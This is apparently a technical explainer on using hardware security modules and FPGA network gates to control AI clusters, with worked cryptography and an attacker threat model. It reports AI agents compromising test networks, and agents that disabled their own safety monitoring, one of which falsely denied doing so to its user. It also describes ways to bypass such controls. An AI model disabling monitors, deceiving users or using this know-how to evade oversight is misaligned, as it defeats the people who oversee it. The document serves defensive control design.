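# Hardware Security Modules and FPGA Detection in AI Control Systems

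## What an AI control system asks of its hardware

An AI control system is the equipment and software outside a model that authorises, limits, records or stops what the model does. A modest one might be a server that screens an AI agent's requests and logs them. More ambitious proposals involve AI chips that stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator keeps renewing their licence. Two kinds of hardware can support such systems. A hardware security module (HSM) is a protected device that generates, stores and uses cryptographic keys without releasing them in readable form. Banks use HSMs to handle customers' PINs. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic circuits the user configures after manufacture, and it can examine network traffic as fast as it arrives.

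Governments also have reasons to want such hardware. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compared the EU, US and UK approaches to large training runs and found that all of them rely on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical way to check them. Ansari also rated 20 proposed hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and judged that the ones a treaty would need most, such as tamper-proof counters on the chip, are the least mature. HSMs and FPGAs are appealing largely because data centres can already buy them.

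### Why the controls belong outside

Suppose one server held the model, the key that signs approvals, the log, and the program that shuts the model down. Anyone who gained administrator rights on it could read the key from memory, rewrite the log, and disable the shutdown program. Theft of the key is probably the worst of these. Copying the key leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and the thief can keep signing valid approvals with the copy after the owner has rebuilt the server.

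Banks reached the same conclusion decades ago. They judged that commercial operating systems would probably never protect PINs well enough, especially from the banks' own staff, so they moved PIN handling to separate hardware, as the security engineer Ross Anderson recounts in his textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance*.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) compare similar options for AI chips in *Part II* of a three-part study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". Ordinary software is the quickest to deploy, but an operator can easily modify or replace it. Firmware, the low-level code inside a device, is harder to change if the device accepts only code signed by the manufacturer. For more robust guarantees, Petrie and Aarne propose a separate processor on the path that data takes into and out of the chip, so that its checks do not require trust in the chip's internal operation. Nvidia's H100 chips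 already count their own operations, but Ansari considers such counters the weakest option against an adversary, because firmware can access them and they were designed for debugging.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operating system, so a key inside it should stay secret even if an attacker breaks into that system. The isolation is only partial, because the TEE still shares a chip, a power supply and usually memory with the workload next to it, and an attacker can exploit that sharing.

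A separate device is still vulnerable because it has to take requests, often from the servers it is supposed to constrain. Anderson judges that the best banking and government modules withstand all known types of physical attack, and fail only when people run insecure software on them or rely on insecure devices to connect them to users. An intruder who controls the server can still request signatures from the HSM, but separation makes the attack harder because every request has to go through an interface that can count, limit and log it.

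### Keys, signatures and trust

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who recorded the hash of a log in March can therefore hash the March entries again in June to check whether anyone has altered them.

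In symmetric cryptography, both parties hold the same secret key. It is fast, so it suits encrypting large amounts of data. It can also show that a message came from someone who holds the key, but anyone who can check such a message can also forge one. This is a problem for a permit that many machines have to check but only one device should issue.

Public-key cryptography solves the problem with a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key freely. To sign a message *m*, the signer computes the hash *H(m)* and combines it with the private key to produce a signature *s*. Anyone can then use the public key to check *s* against *m*, and the check should succeed only if the matching private key produced *s* for exactly that message. Many machines can therefore hold the public key without giving a thief who breaks into them the ability to sign messages.

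An old message with a valid signature remains valid, so an attacker might record last week's permit and send it again. The usual defence is a nonce, a number meant for a single use. The receiver picks a fresh one, the signer includes it in the signed message, and a replayed message then contains the wrong number. (Some signature schemes also need a nonce inside the signing calculation itself.)

The root of trust is the component that everyone assumes behaves correctly, and their trust in the other components depends on it. In many laptops and servers, it is a small security chip that supports the checks made at start-up. If the root of trust is faulty, later checks can all succeed without showing that the other components can be trusted.

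Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the software it has loaded. Typically, a remote party sends a nonce, and the device returns the nonce and hashes of its software, signed with a key that stays inside the device. The remote party compares the hashes with a list of approved versions and traces the signing key to a manufacturer through a chain of certificates.

### The two devices and their protection

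In an AI control system, the HSM only holds the private key, applies a few rules about who may use it and for what, and returns signatures. Anderson describes early HSMs as microcomputers in robust metal cases, with a special key memory that lost its contents when somebody opened the lid. Engineers call this erasure of keys and other secrets zeroisation.

An FPGA contains a large array of small logic elements with configurable wiring between them. A file called the bitstream sets what each element computes and how the elements connect. This creates a circuit for one task, in which many parts work at the same time, whereas an ordinary processor fetches instructions and carries them out. Anyone who can replace the bitstream can make a filter let everything through, so the bitstream is as sensitive as any cryptographic key.

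Three terms describe how such devices are protected against physical intrusion. A tamper-evident device shows that an intrusion happened, as a seal on a box does. A tamper-resistant device makes intrusion difficult, for example by burying its circuits in hard epoxy. A tamper-responsive device reacts to intrusion, usually by zeroising its keys. High-end HSMs do this with a mesh of fine conductors that triggers the erasure when broken. A good product combines these properties. Anderson's chapter uses "tamper resistance" loosely for the whole field.

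How much protection a device needs depends on its purpose, and specialists differ somewhat on this. Ansari argues that AI hardware governance should require tamper evidence, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors verify what states do with nuclear material. Petrie and Aarne agree as far as verification goes. Tamper evidence deters a covert adversary, who wants to cheat without getting caught, but does little against an overt one, who is willing to break the seal openly and carry on. For a promise about how someone will use chips in future, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can get round the rules. Their distinction seems right for any system with a stop function, since inspectors may discover a broken seal too late to stop anything.

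### A cluster behind one link

The running example is an imaginary company whose AI cluster connects to the outside world through a single link carrying 100 gigabits per second. An FPGA on the link acts as an inline gate, a device that data must pass through and that can block it. An HSM in a separate locked cabinet signs permits and logs.

The system must authorise, inspect and record traffic, and stop it when necessary. Suppose a job on the cluster needs to send results to a customer. A server submits a request to the HSM. Once the required people have approved it, the HSM signs a permit allowing the job to send up to 50 gigabytes to a given address before 6 pm. The gate checks the signature using its copy of the HSM's public key and opens for traffic that fits the permit. As the data flows, the FPGA counts bytes and checks the traffic for forbidden patterns. It sends a summary to the HSM,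 which signs it and adds it to the log. The gate closes if a forbidden pattern appears or the permit runs out.

The speed of the link explains the division of labour. At full rate it carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, so a one-terabyte file, which could hold the weights of a large model, would take 80 seconds to transfer. No human reviewer can act in that time, and HSMs suit short messages rather than heavy traffic. The FPGA can keep up, but it parses whatever the network delivers, so it is a poor place to keep the most valuable key.

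Permits that expire also make the stop function harder to defeat. An attacker could block a stop command, but with short-lived permits the attacker has to obtain new ones, because the gate closes when none arrive. The drawback is that a broken HSM also stops the company's legitimate work, so the owner will want a spare.

The gate has two limits. A second cable or a hidden radio would bypass it, and closing it disconnects the cluster but doesn't stop the chips inside from computing. Stopping them requires a separate way to cut their power or revoke their permission to run.

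### Five attackers

A claim that a device is "secure" means little unless it specifies the attacker. The table lists five attackers and what each can reach in the running example.

| Attacker | Within reach | Normally out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Services open to the network and, after a break-in, the servers behind them, including those that send requests to the HSM | Cables, cabinets and anything else that needs hands |
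| AI agent holding valid credentials | Whatever its account allows: code, settings, job queues, permit requests, messages to staff | The hardware itself, and systems its credentials do not open, unless it also breaks in |
| Insider | Passwords, a share of a master key, bitstream updates, maintenance visits | Steps that need a second person, if staff follow the rules |
| Operator with physical possession | Every board, cable, power supply and enclosure, for as long as the work takes | The manufacturer's signing keys, and secrets that the device erases in time |
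| State able to alter the supply chain | Designs, factories, firmware and shipments, before the owner installs anything | Parts from suppliers beyond its influence |

Attackers can combine, of course. A state can recruit an insider, and an intruder can steal an agent's credentials.

IBM proposed a shorter list of attackers in 1991, when it launched one of its security modules: clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. Anderson calls the scheme a bit dated, because clever outsiders now rent equipment that only funded organisations used to own, and university teams do the work of national laboratories. He describes the service engineer as the hardest opponent for early HSMs, able to disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next.

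The operator with physical possession matters more in AI than in banking. A bank wants its HSM to work, but a company or country under a licence or treaty may own the device that restrains it. Such an operator can measure a side channel, which is information that leaks through timing, power use, memory traffic or another physical effect. It can also use fault injection, which means disturbing a chip, for example with a voltage pulse, to cause an error that the operator can exploit. Neither method necessarily leaves a mark on the case. The state in the last row may not need to visit if it changed the device before delivery.

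### Why an AI agent is on the list

An AI agent doesn't fit well into any of IBM's attacker classes because it has an insider's access but can't physically handle the hardware. Evidence from 2026 makes it hard to doubt that an agent has enough skill to be a threat, though one could doubt it until recently.

The evidence on skill comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated company network. The two OpenAI models compromised it in every completed run without human help, although its designers had planted no route for them to find. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, as Thesis9 reported in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

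The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave them a head start. AISI nonetheless called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to the AFP story in Dunya News, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A simulated company network is a reasonable stand-in for the servers around the HSM and the FPGA, but the test does not show whether a model could get a key out of the HSM itself.

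Agents have also gained access to real systems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did so during security evaluations over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. An agent that already holds valid credentials does not have to find them first.

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring during ordinary coding tasks, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not done so. OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI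 says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be a "benign" kind of over-persistence, but said that it had no satisfying explanation yet. The motive matters less to the design of a control system than one might expect, because an agent with access to its monitor can remove it either by misreading instructions or on purpose. In the running example, the agent's account should therefore have no authority over the FPGA's bitstream, the HSM's signing rules or the stored log. The agent will still need to request permits as part of its work, and a misbehaving agent's request can look exactly like a legitimate one.

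## How a hardware security module keeps a key secret

According to Microsoft's *Shrinking the trusted computing base for sensitive cloud workloads*, signing services often hold the most valuable key in a system while sharing a machine with logging agents and web routers that never need it. In the running example, that key signs permits. Even if the key is in an HSM, an attacker might obtain it when staff create, back up or replace it, or while it is in use.

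### Generating the permit key

In ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, the private key is a random whole number *d*, between 1 and roughly 2^256 for the common P-256 curve. The public key is *Q* = *dG*, where *G* is a fixed public point on the curve and *dG* means *d* copies of *G* added together using the curve's addition rule. Computing *Q* from *d* takes well under a second, but nobody knows a practical way to compute *d* from *Q* on an ordinary computer.

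All of this depends on *d* being hard to guess. If a faulty generator could produce only 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) different values, an attacker could compute the public key for each one, probably within a day, and see which matched. HSMs therefore take their randomness from hardware, usually electrical noise, and use it to seed an algorithm that produces as many random bits as the module needs.

The HSM should generate the permit key itself. If staff generated the key on a laptop and then imported it, a copy might remain on the laptop, outside the HSM's protection.

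### Using a key through a handle

Programs usually reach an HSM through PKCS#11, a standard programming interface that most vendors support. To get a permit signed, the server opens a session, logs in with a PIN and looks up the permit key by its label. The module returns a handle, a number such as 42 that refers to an object inside the module. The server then sends the handle and the hash of the permit. The module checks that this user may sign with object 42 and returns a 64-byte signature. A thief can't use the handle because it has no meaning outside the module.

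Each key also has attributes that determine what the module will do with it. Marking the permit key "sensitive" prevents the module from revealing it in readable form. Marking it non-extractable prevents applications from exporting it even in encrypted form. A program can add either restriction later but can't remove it. Two other attributes show whether the key has had these restrictions ever since the module generated it, so an auditor can spot a key that somebody imported from a laptop.

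Other attributes restrict what a key can be used for, and careless combinations can expose secret keys. If one key may both encrypt other keys for export and decrypt ordinary data, a user could export a secret key in encrypted form, send the result back to the module as ordinary data, and receive the secret key unencrypted.

PKCS#11 does not define permits, so the module would sign the hash of a 5,000-gigabyte permit just as it would sign that of a 50-gigabyte one. The company could enforce its limits in a program on the server, but an intruder there could bypass the program, so it is safer to enforce them inside the module. IBM's latest plug-in HSM, the 4770, lets customers add custom functions that run within the secure enclosure, according to IBM's data sheet. The drawback is that any mistake in the custom code is also inside the enclosure.

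### Backup, rotation and destruction

HSMs eventually fail, and in the running example the gate stays closed when the HSM fails. A spare needs the same permit key, but exporting that key in readable form would defeat the HSM's purpose. With key wrapping, the module instead encrypts the permit key with a second key, the wrapping key, and adds an authentication code that reveals any alteration. A spare module that holds the same wrapping key can check the code, decrypt the permit key and take over. Applications can't request a wrapped copy of a non-extractable key, so administrators need a separate backup function.

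In its PKCS#11 mode, the 4770 also uses wrapping for everyday storage, keeping most secrets outside the HSM in wrapped form. IBM says this allows a potentially unlimited number of users. Keys can therefore leave the HSM, but only in wrapped form, and their secrecy then depends on the wrapping key. Administrators can clone that key to another card, but the module accepts it only in encrypted form. IBM also offers a way to move keys between systems with their attributes intact, because a non-extractable key might otherwise become extractable when restored from a backup.

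Rotation means replacing a key on a schedule, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen key if nobody notices the theft. The company generates a new key pair in the HSM, gives the gate the new public key, and starts signing with the new private key. The gate accepts both keys until the last old permit expires, possibly the same evening, and then drops the old one. Delivery of the new public key needs as much protection as the private key, because anyone who can put their own public key into the gate can sign permits without access to the HSM.

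Wrapped copies make a key harder to destroy. Deleting the wrapped key from a server leaves any copies in the server's backups. Erasing the wrapping key makes all the copies unreadable, but it also destroys every other key that depends on it, and it fails if somebody has kept a clone of the wrapping key in a safe. For the permit key, the most dependable step is probably to make the gate reject the old public key, so that surviving copies of the private key no longer open it.

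### Approval by three of five

People have to load the first wrapping key and decide who may administer the module, and banks did this badly for years. Early HSMs took their master keys from removable memory chips or from numbers typed at a console, so staff could steal a chip or copy the number, as Anderson recounts in *Tamper Resistance*. Banks then split each master key into two or three components and gave them to different departments, but managers often handed all the components to the service engineer to save effort. One dishonest engineer got managers to type the components into a laptop that was recording every keystroke.

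Many modules now use M-of-N approval, in which a sensitive action needs approval from any M of N named people. In a 3-of-5 scheme for the AI cluster, the company might give smart cards to its head of security, an operations manager, a safety researcher, a board member and an outside auditor. Each card holds a private key, and the HSM stores the five matching public keys. To change the signing rules, somebody drafts a command containing a nonce, and three of the cardholders read and sign it. The module carries out the command only after verifying three different signatures. IBM builds the same principle into the 4770's PKCS#11 mode.

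The scheme allows ten different groups of three officers. The company stays in control if officers lose two cards, but a third loss locks it out. It takes three corrupt officers to change the rules. If each officer independently had a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance of three or more being corrupt would be about 0.1%, compared with 5% for a single administrator. The officers are unlikely to be fully independent, though. Officers who share a boss may sign whatever the boss forwards, and an AI agent that can message staff could send the same misleading request to all five.

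Quorums suit rare decisions. Three officers could hardly read hundreds of permits a day carefully, so the company would probably use the quorum for rule changes, backups and unusually large transfers, and use fixed rules for the rest.

The officers may also need to keep a copy of the wrapping key in case both modules fail. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir invented, lets them do so without trusting any one of them with it. Treat the key as a number *s*, pick two random numbers *a* and *b*, and define

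*f(x)* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*² (mod *p*)

for a prime *p* larger than any possible key. Officer 1 receives *f*(1), officer 2 receives *f*(2), and so on. Any three points determine the curve and therefore *s*, while two points are compatible with every possible value of *s*. With the toy values *p* = 17, *s* = 11, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, the five shares are 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15. The first three officers can recover the secret by computing 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 6 − 9 + 14 = 11. They should do this inside a module, because a computer that combines the shares learns the key. Signing commands by quorum avoids this risk, since nobody ever has to assemble a secret.

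The company would set this up at a key ceremony, a scripted meeting with witnesses. The participants check the module's serial number and firmware, register the five cards, generate the wrapping key and the permit key, and load the spare. They then write down the hash of the new public key and confirm that the gate holds the same one. The witnesses sign the record. An auditor two years later would have little other evidence that nobody made an extra copy of the keys during the ceremony.

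### Inside the IBM 4765

IBM (2012) published an unusually detailed security policy for the 4765, a plug-in card with a sealed module on it. The card is old (it was first validated in February 2011, according to Cryptsoft's copy of its certificate record), but it is still a good example because the policy explains what each component does.

A request from the server passes through the card's PCI Express connector into the sealed module. There, two identical processors run the operating system and the customer's application in parallel, so that the module can detect a fault in either one. Dedicated circuits do the cryptographic arithmetic. The module also contains a hardware random number generator and its own clock. The server can't change this clock, which makes it useful for permits that expire at a set time, such as 6 pm.

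A separate service processor controls start-up, decides which software may load, and protects the module's own secrets. Access-control logic in the hardware lets the service processor reset the application processors at any time and prevents them from writing to the memory that holds the program code. A malicious application therefore can't rewrite the software it runs on. It can still leak any key it handles, and IBM gives no guarantee about third-party code.

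The module keeps its most important secrets in a small battery-backed memory chip, the only one that stores lasting secrets in readable form. Other chips hold data encrypted under keys stored in this chip. In an emergency, the module only has to wipe this chip, which takes microseconds, to make everything else unreadable.

### How the module detects an intrusion

A conductive mesh is a sheet of fine conducting lines folded around the electronics. A circuit inside the mesh monitors the lines continuously. A drill that cuts a line breaks its connection, and a probe that touches two lines may short them together. The circuit treats either change as an attack. To go unnoticed, a hole must be small enough to fit between the lines.

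An attacker can try to defeat the lines by finding them first and connecting a bypass around the spot to be drilled. This worked on early designs. IBM's first version, in the mid-1980s, used loops of thin wire set in epoxy, and Anderson explains in *Tamper Resistance* that an attacker could slowly erode the epoxy with a sandblaster until the wires appeared. For the later 4758, IBM printed four overlapping zigzag patterns into a plastic sheet and embedded it in a chemically similar material, which makes it hard for an attacker even to see where the conductors run. Anderson's team spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking the 4758 and never found a way through its hardware.

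Attackers can also try to prevent the erasure. Below about −20 °C, static memory can retain its contents for several seconds after losing power, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An attacker could freeze the module, cut the power, break in and read the chips on another machine. The 4765 therefore treats extreme temperatures as an attack, with sensors on the protected chip and elsewhere in the module in case an attacker cools only one part. It also monitors voltage, because a supply voltage that is too high or too low can interfere with the alarm circuit or make a chip miscalculate.

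Memory can also become imprinted with values it holds for a long time. In one module that had used the same master keys for years, about 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values at power-on, which was enough to recover the keys. The 4765 counters this by regularly inverting every stored bit, so that no cell holds the same value for long. Ionising radiation can also burn data into memory, so the better modules have radiation alarms. IBM put radiation sensors in the 4758, but the only environmental sensors mentioned in its policy for the 4765 are for temperature and voltage.

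Batteries on the card run the sensors and preserve the key memory when the card has no mains power, such as during storage or shipping. IBM describes the protection as active from the moment the module leaves the factory. If the mesh breaks, the circuit uses battery power to wipe the key memory. Removing the batteries doesn't help an attacker, because the memory needs power to retain the keys. This also means the owner can lose the keys by letting the batteries run down.

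The sensors also cause false alarms, especially in response to temperature. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, and Anderson's team bought modules on eBay that arrived dead. IBM ships the 4770 in an insulated box with gel packs and specifies a temperature between −34 °C and +60 °C in transit and at least +1 °C in storage. Outside these limits, the sensors can disable the card permanently.

Manufacturers disagree about what should happen after a tamper alarm. IBM made the 4765 and its successors impossible to revive, which let it remove the secrets that earlier models had kept for revival. Luna HSMs lock until the appropriate authority clears the tamper event or someone resets the module, according to Thales' *Tamper Protection*. Locking suits a bank better because the bank can use the module again after a false alarm. For an AI cluster whose operator might be the attacker, permanent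 shutdown looks better, provided that the gate closes when permits stop. An operator who set off the alarm by putting the HSM in a freezer would then only cause an outage.

Some events, such as somebody pulling the 4765 out of its slot, don't erase the keys by default. The module records the removal, and its software can erase the keys in response. An AI control system should probably do this, since there would rarely be a legitimate reason to move the card and the company would have a spare.

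### The four FIPS 140-3 levels

Buyers can't test the physical defences of every HSM they consider, so they look for a certificate. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Independent accredited laboratories test each module, and a joint US and Canadian programme then reviews the results, according to *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The programme has over 1,000 active validated modules. US federal agencies have little choice but to use validated modules, because NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

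FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012, which sets four levels. The table gives the main differences for hardware.

| Level | Physical protection | Operator login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | None required |
| 2 | Opaque casing, with seals or coatings that show tampering | By role, such as "administrator" |
| 3 | Hard casing or resin; opening a cover or door erases the keys; sensors or laboratory tests deal with abnormal temperature and voltage | By individual identity |
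| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys; active protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and against fault injection | By individual identity, with more than one factor |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 is much larger than the others. Anderson recounts in *Tamper Resistance* that IBM engineers originally proposed six levels, and that the first version of the standard used their lowest three as Levels 1 to 3 and their sixth as Level 4. He found that experts could often break Level 3 devices easily. Many of the better commercial products aimed for an unofficial "level 3.5". His experience comes from older versions of the standard, but the new one has few major technical changes, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. Level 4 seems the sensible minimum against an operator who can keep the HSM for as long as an attack takes.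 Level 3 may be enough in a cabinet that other people guard and inspect.

A validation applies to one module with particular firmware in a particular configuration. It doesn't cover the application that calls the module, the people who hold the cards, or the ceremony that produced the first keys, as 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) points out. It can also leave out some of the software inside the enclosure. The 4765's validation covered the start-up code and the layer that controls what loads, but not most of the operating system or the application, where a customer's permit rules would go. Certified modules have also shipped with serious software flaws.

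808bits also repeats a sales engineer's remark that over 90% of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs from one major vendor turn FIPS mode off. The figure is second-hand and could be very different in reality. It is still worth checking which mode an HSM is running in, because the certificate describes a configuration that the owner may no longer be using.

On 21 September 2026, NIST moved the remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to its historical list (one NIST schedule gives the date as 22 September). Federal agencies can still use these modules and buy more of them, but only for existing systems. New systems should use modules validated under FIPS 140-3, which normally stay on the active list for five years. If NIST revokes a certificate, agencies may no longer use the module at all.

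The change affects some of the strongest hardware. The IBM 4769, the 4770's predecessor, had a Level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-2, and NIST's *Certificate #4079* now lists it as historical because of "sunsetting". The card did not become weaker when its status changed. NIST had warned that buyers might have a limited choice of FIPS 140-3 modules for several years. A private AI company can ignore a module's status unless a contract or regulator requires otherwise, but a government that made HSMs a licence condition would probably apply its own procurement rules and face the same shortage.

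### Appliances, cards, clouds and built-in chips

A network appliance is a separate box that many servers can share. A plug-in card like the 4770 goes inside one server, although other machines can reach it through that server. Both stay in the owner's possession, so the owner has to arrange spares, backups and updates.

Cloud providers do much of that work for their customers. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, Key Vault Premium gives customers access to a shared pool of HSMs, Managed HSM gives each customer dedicated instances, and Cloud HSM lets customers administer their own cluster while Microsoft patches it. One of the Marvell adapters behind these services can hold up to 100,000 key pairs and perform over a million operations per second. Microsoft is retiring an older service in which customers rented whole Luna appliances. That service stopped taking new customers in August 2025, and Microsoft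 will support existing ones until 31 July 2028. According to Microsoft, programs written for PKCS#11 can also use Cloud HSM, which makes it easier to move from the older service.

The newest option is a chip built into the server. Microsoft designed the Azure Integrated HSM for every new server in its data centres and announced in April 2026 that it would open the firmware, driver and other software to the public. *Open-source Integrated HSM for hardware security* (Russinovich and Dighe, 2026) presented the chip as an open-source technology on 13 October. By then, Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle were forming a working group to turn the idea into an open industry specification, according to the press release *Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle Establish OCP Working Group* in Design & Reuse.

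The built-in chip lets a server use a key quickly without exposing it. A server that uses a remote HSM has to wait for the network at every operation, so some owners release the key to the server, where an intruder can find it in memory. Microsoft's *Azure Integrated HSM Firmware* describes the chip as having one processor for secure start-up and attestation, another for cryptography and key management, and three more for moving data quickly. The hardware divides the chip into partitions, so each customer's workload can use its own keys without reading them.

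A remote HSM that signs a permit receives a hash and returns a signature, and the key stays inside the HSM. The companies claim in their press release that network HSMs require keys to cross the network or sit in unprotected memory, but this applies only to systems that release the key.

The main problem with using the Integrated HSM for the permit key is that it is a cache. According to Microsoft's technical documentation, keys in it disappear when the virtual machine reboots, so the permanent key has to be kept somewhere else. At general availability, the service worked only on Windows virtual machines with at least eight processor cores, and customers had to opt in. The technical documentation excludes confidential virtual machines, which run in a TEE, but the firmware page includes them.

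Microsoft's pages also differ on certification. The overview of its HSM services describes the chips as validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3, but the firmware page says only that Microsoft designed them to meet that level. A buyer should ask for the certificate number. Microsoft's April announcement calls Level 3 "the gold standard", but FIPS 140-3 also has a higher level, Level 4.

Publishing the firmware is an improvement because customers and regulators can read the code and an independent audit report instead of relying on Microsoft's claims. They still need evidence that the chip in a given server runs that code, and they can learn little about the silicon from reading firmware.

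| Type | Who has physical possession | Main advantage | Main drawback for the permit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network appliance | The owner | Can sit in its own locked cabinet, away from the servers | The owner must run the spares and backups |
| Plug-in card | The owner | Some models have reached Level 4 | Whoever maintains the server can remove the card |
| Cloud HSM | The cloud provider | The provider handles patching and failures | Permits depend on the provider and an outside connection |
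| Built-in chip | Whoever runs the server, often a cloud provider | Fast, with no network delay | The Azure chip loses its keys at reboot |

An appliance or a card in a dedicated machine seems the best fit for the running example, kept in a cabinet that the cluster's administrators can't open alone. The company signs so few permits that speed hardly matters. A cloud HSM would be awkward because requests and permits would have to cross the cluster's only link to the outside world. The gate is supposed to close that link, and the company would need to leave a permanent opening in it. Built-in chips make more sense for the servers' own short-lived keys, since losing one at reboot does little harm.

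## What signatures and attestation prove

An HSM can keep the permit key secret for years and still sign a permit that lets a thief copy the model. The gate opens for any valid permit, so the company has to know what a valid signature does and doesn't prove. The same applies to attestation, which a customer or regulator might use to check what software an AI chip has loaded.

### From request to signature

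When a server in the running example requests a permit, the HSM first authenticates the caller, usually with a PIN or a certificate. Authentication shows only that the caller holds the server's credentials, and an intruder who has taken over the server holds them too.

Next, in the policy check, code inside the HSM compares the permit with the company's rules, such as a list of approved addresses, a maximum transfer size, and the approvals needed for that type of transfer.

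The HSM should then hash the permit itself, using the same bytes that it checked. It can't apply the policy check to a hash alone. If the server sends both a permit and a hash, an intruder can pair a harmless permit with the hash of one for 5,000 gigabytes.

After computing the signature, the HSM writes an audit record with the caller's account, the permit's hash, the time and a serial number. It should store this record before it releases the signature. If the power fails between the two steps, the log will then contain a record of a permit that nobody received. If the HSM released the signature first, a power cut could leave a working permit with no record. The serial numbers help an auditor spot deletions, since a jump from 5,001 to 5,003 means that record 5,002 is missing.

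### The arithmetic of an ECDSA signature

As before, *d* is the private key and *Q* = *dG* is the public key. The multiples of *G* repeat every *n* steps, so multiplying *G* by a number gives the same result as multiplying it by that number's remainder after division by *n*.

To sign a hash *h*, the HSM picks a fresh secret nonce *k* between 1 and *n* − 1. It computes the point *kG* and takes the point's first coordinate, modulo *n*, as *r*. It then computes

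*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *k*⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k* modulo *n*. The signature is the pair (*r*, *s*), with 32 bytes for each number on the P-256 curve.

For an example with small numbers, let *n* = 101, *d* = 17, *k* = 5 and *h* = 10, and suppose the curve gives *r* = 33. Then *h* + *rd* = 10 + 561 = 571, which is 66 modulo 101. The inverse of 5 is 81, because 5 × 81 = 405 = 4 × 101 + 1. Multiplying 81 by 66 gives 5,346, which is 94 modulo 101, so *s* = 94.

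The gate checks the signature by computing (*h*/*s*)*G* + (*r*/*s*)*Q*, where division means multiplying by an inverse. In the example this is 13*G* + 53*Q*. Since *Q* = 17*G*, the sum is (13 + 901)*G* = 914*G*, which is the same point as 5*G*. The first coordinate of that point is 33, so the signature passes. The gate does not need 5 or 17 for this calculation.

Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can rearrange the equation to find the private key:

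*d* = *r*⁻¹(*sk* − *h*) mod *n*

Here *sk* − *h* = 470 − 10 = 460, which is 56 modulo 101, and the inverse of 33 is 49. Multiplying 56 by 49 gives 2,744, which is 17 modulo 101, so the private key is 17. The attacker doesn't have to open the HSM, because anyone who has the signed permit can get *r*, *s* and *h*.

Using the same *k* twice is just as bad. If the HSM signs a second permit with *h* = 20 and *k* = 5, it gets *s* = 96. The two hashes differ by 10 and the two values of *s* by 2, so an attacker can compute *k* = 10/2 = 5 and then the private key. The repeat is easy to spot because both signatures contain the same *r*. Many implementations therefore compute *k* from the private key and the message, so that a weak random number generator can't cause a repeat.

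A valid signature therefore shows that somebody used *d*. It shows that the HSM made the signature only if nobody else has *d*.

### Weights, permits and logs

A large model's weights usually fill many files. To sign them, the company hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and has the HSM sign the manifest. A server that loads the model checks the signature, hashes each file again, and compares the results with the manifest. HashiCorp, which makes software for running cloud systems, signs ordinary software in much the same way. Its signature covers a file of hashes that customers can use to check their downloads, according to its *HCSEC-2022-11* (2022).

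Model signing protects against a damaged or substituted file, but not against a model that somebody poisoned before it was signed. An older model with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the server needs a minimum version number as well as a public key.

A signed permit needs enough detail to rule out other uses. If it left out the destination address, a thief could use it to send data anywhere. If it didn't name the gate, the permit would also work at any other gate that trusts the same key. The gate also has to keep a running byte count for each permit, or a server could present the same 50-gigabyte permit ten times and send 500 gigabytes.

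If the FPGA produces 10 million log entries a month, an HSM that makes 1,000 signatures a second would need almost three hours to sign them one by one. The HSM could instead sign a single hash of the whole log, but an auditor would then need the whole log, which is 2 gigabytes at 200 bytes per entry, to check one entry.

A Merkle tree needs only one signature and still gives short proofs. For a log with four entries, the HSM, or a server working for it, hashes each entry to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It hashes *a* and *b* together, hashes *c* and *d* together, and then hashes those two results to get the root, which the HSM signs. To check the second entry, an auditor needs the entry itself, the hash *a*, and the combined hash of *c* and *d*. The auditor recomputes the root from these and compares it with the signed one, which won't match if the entry has changed.

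Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below. Ten million entries need 24 levels of pairing, because 2^23 is about 8.4 million and 2^24 is about 16.8 million. A proof contains at most one hash per level, so it needs at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes with 32-byte hashes.

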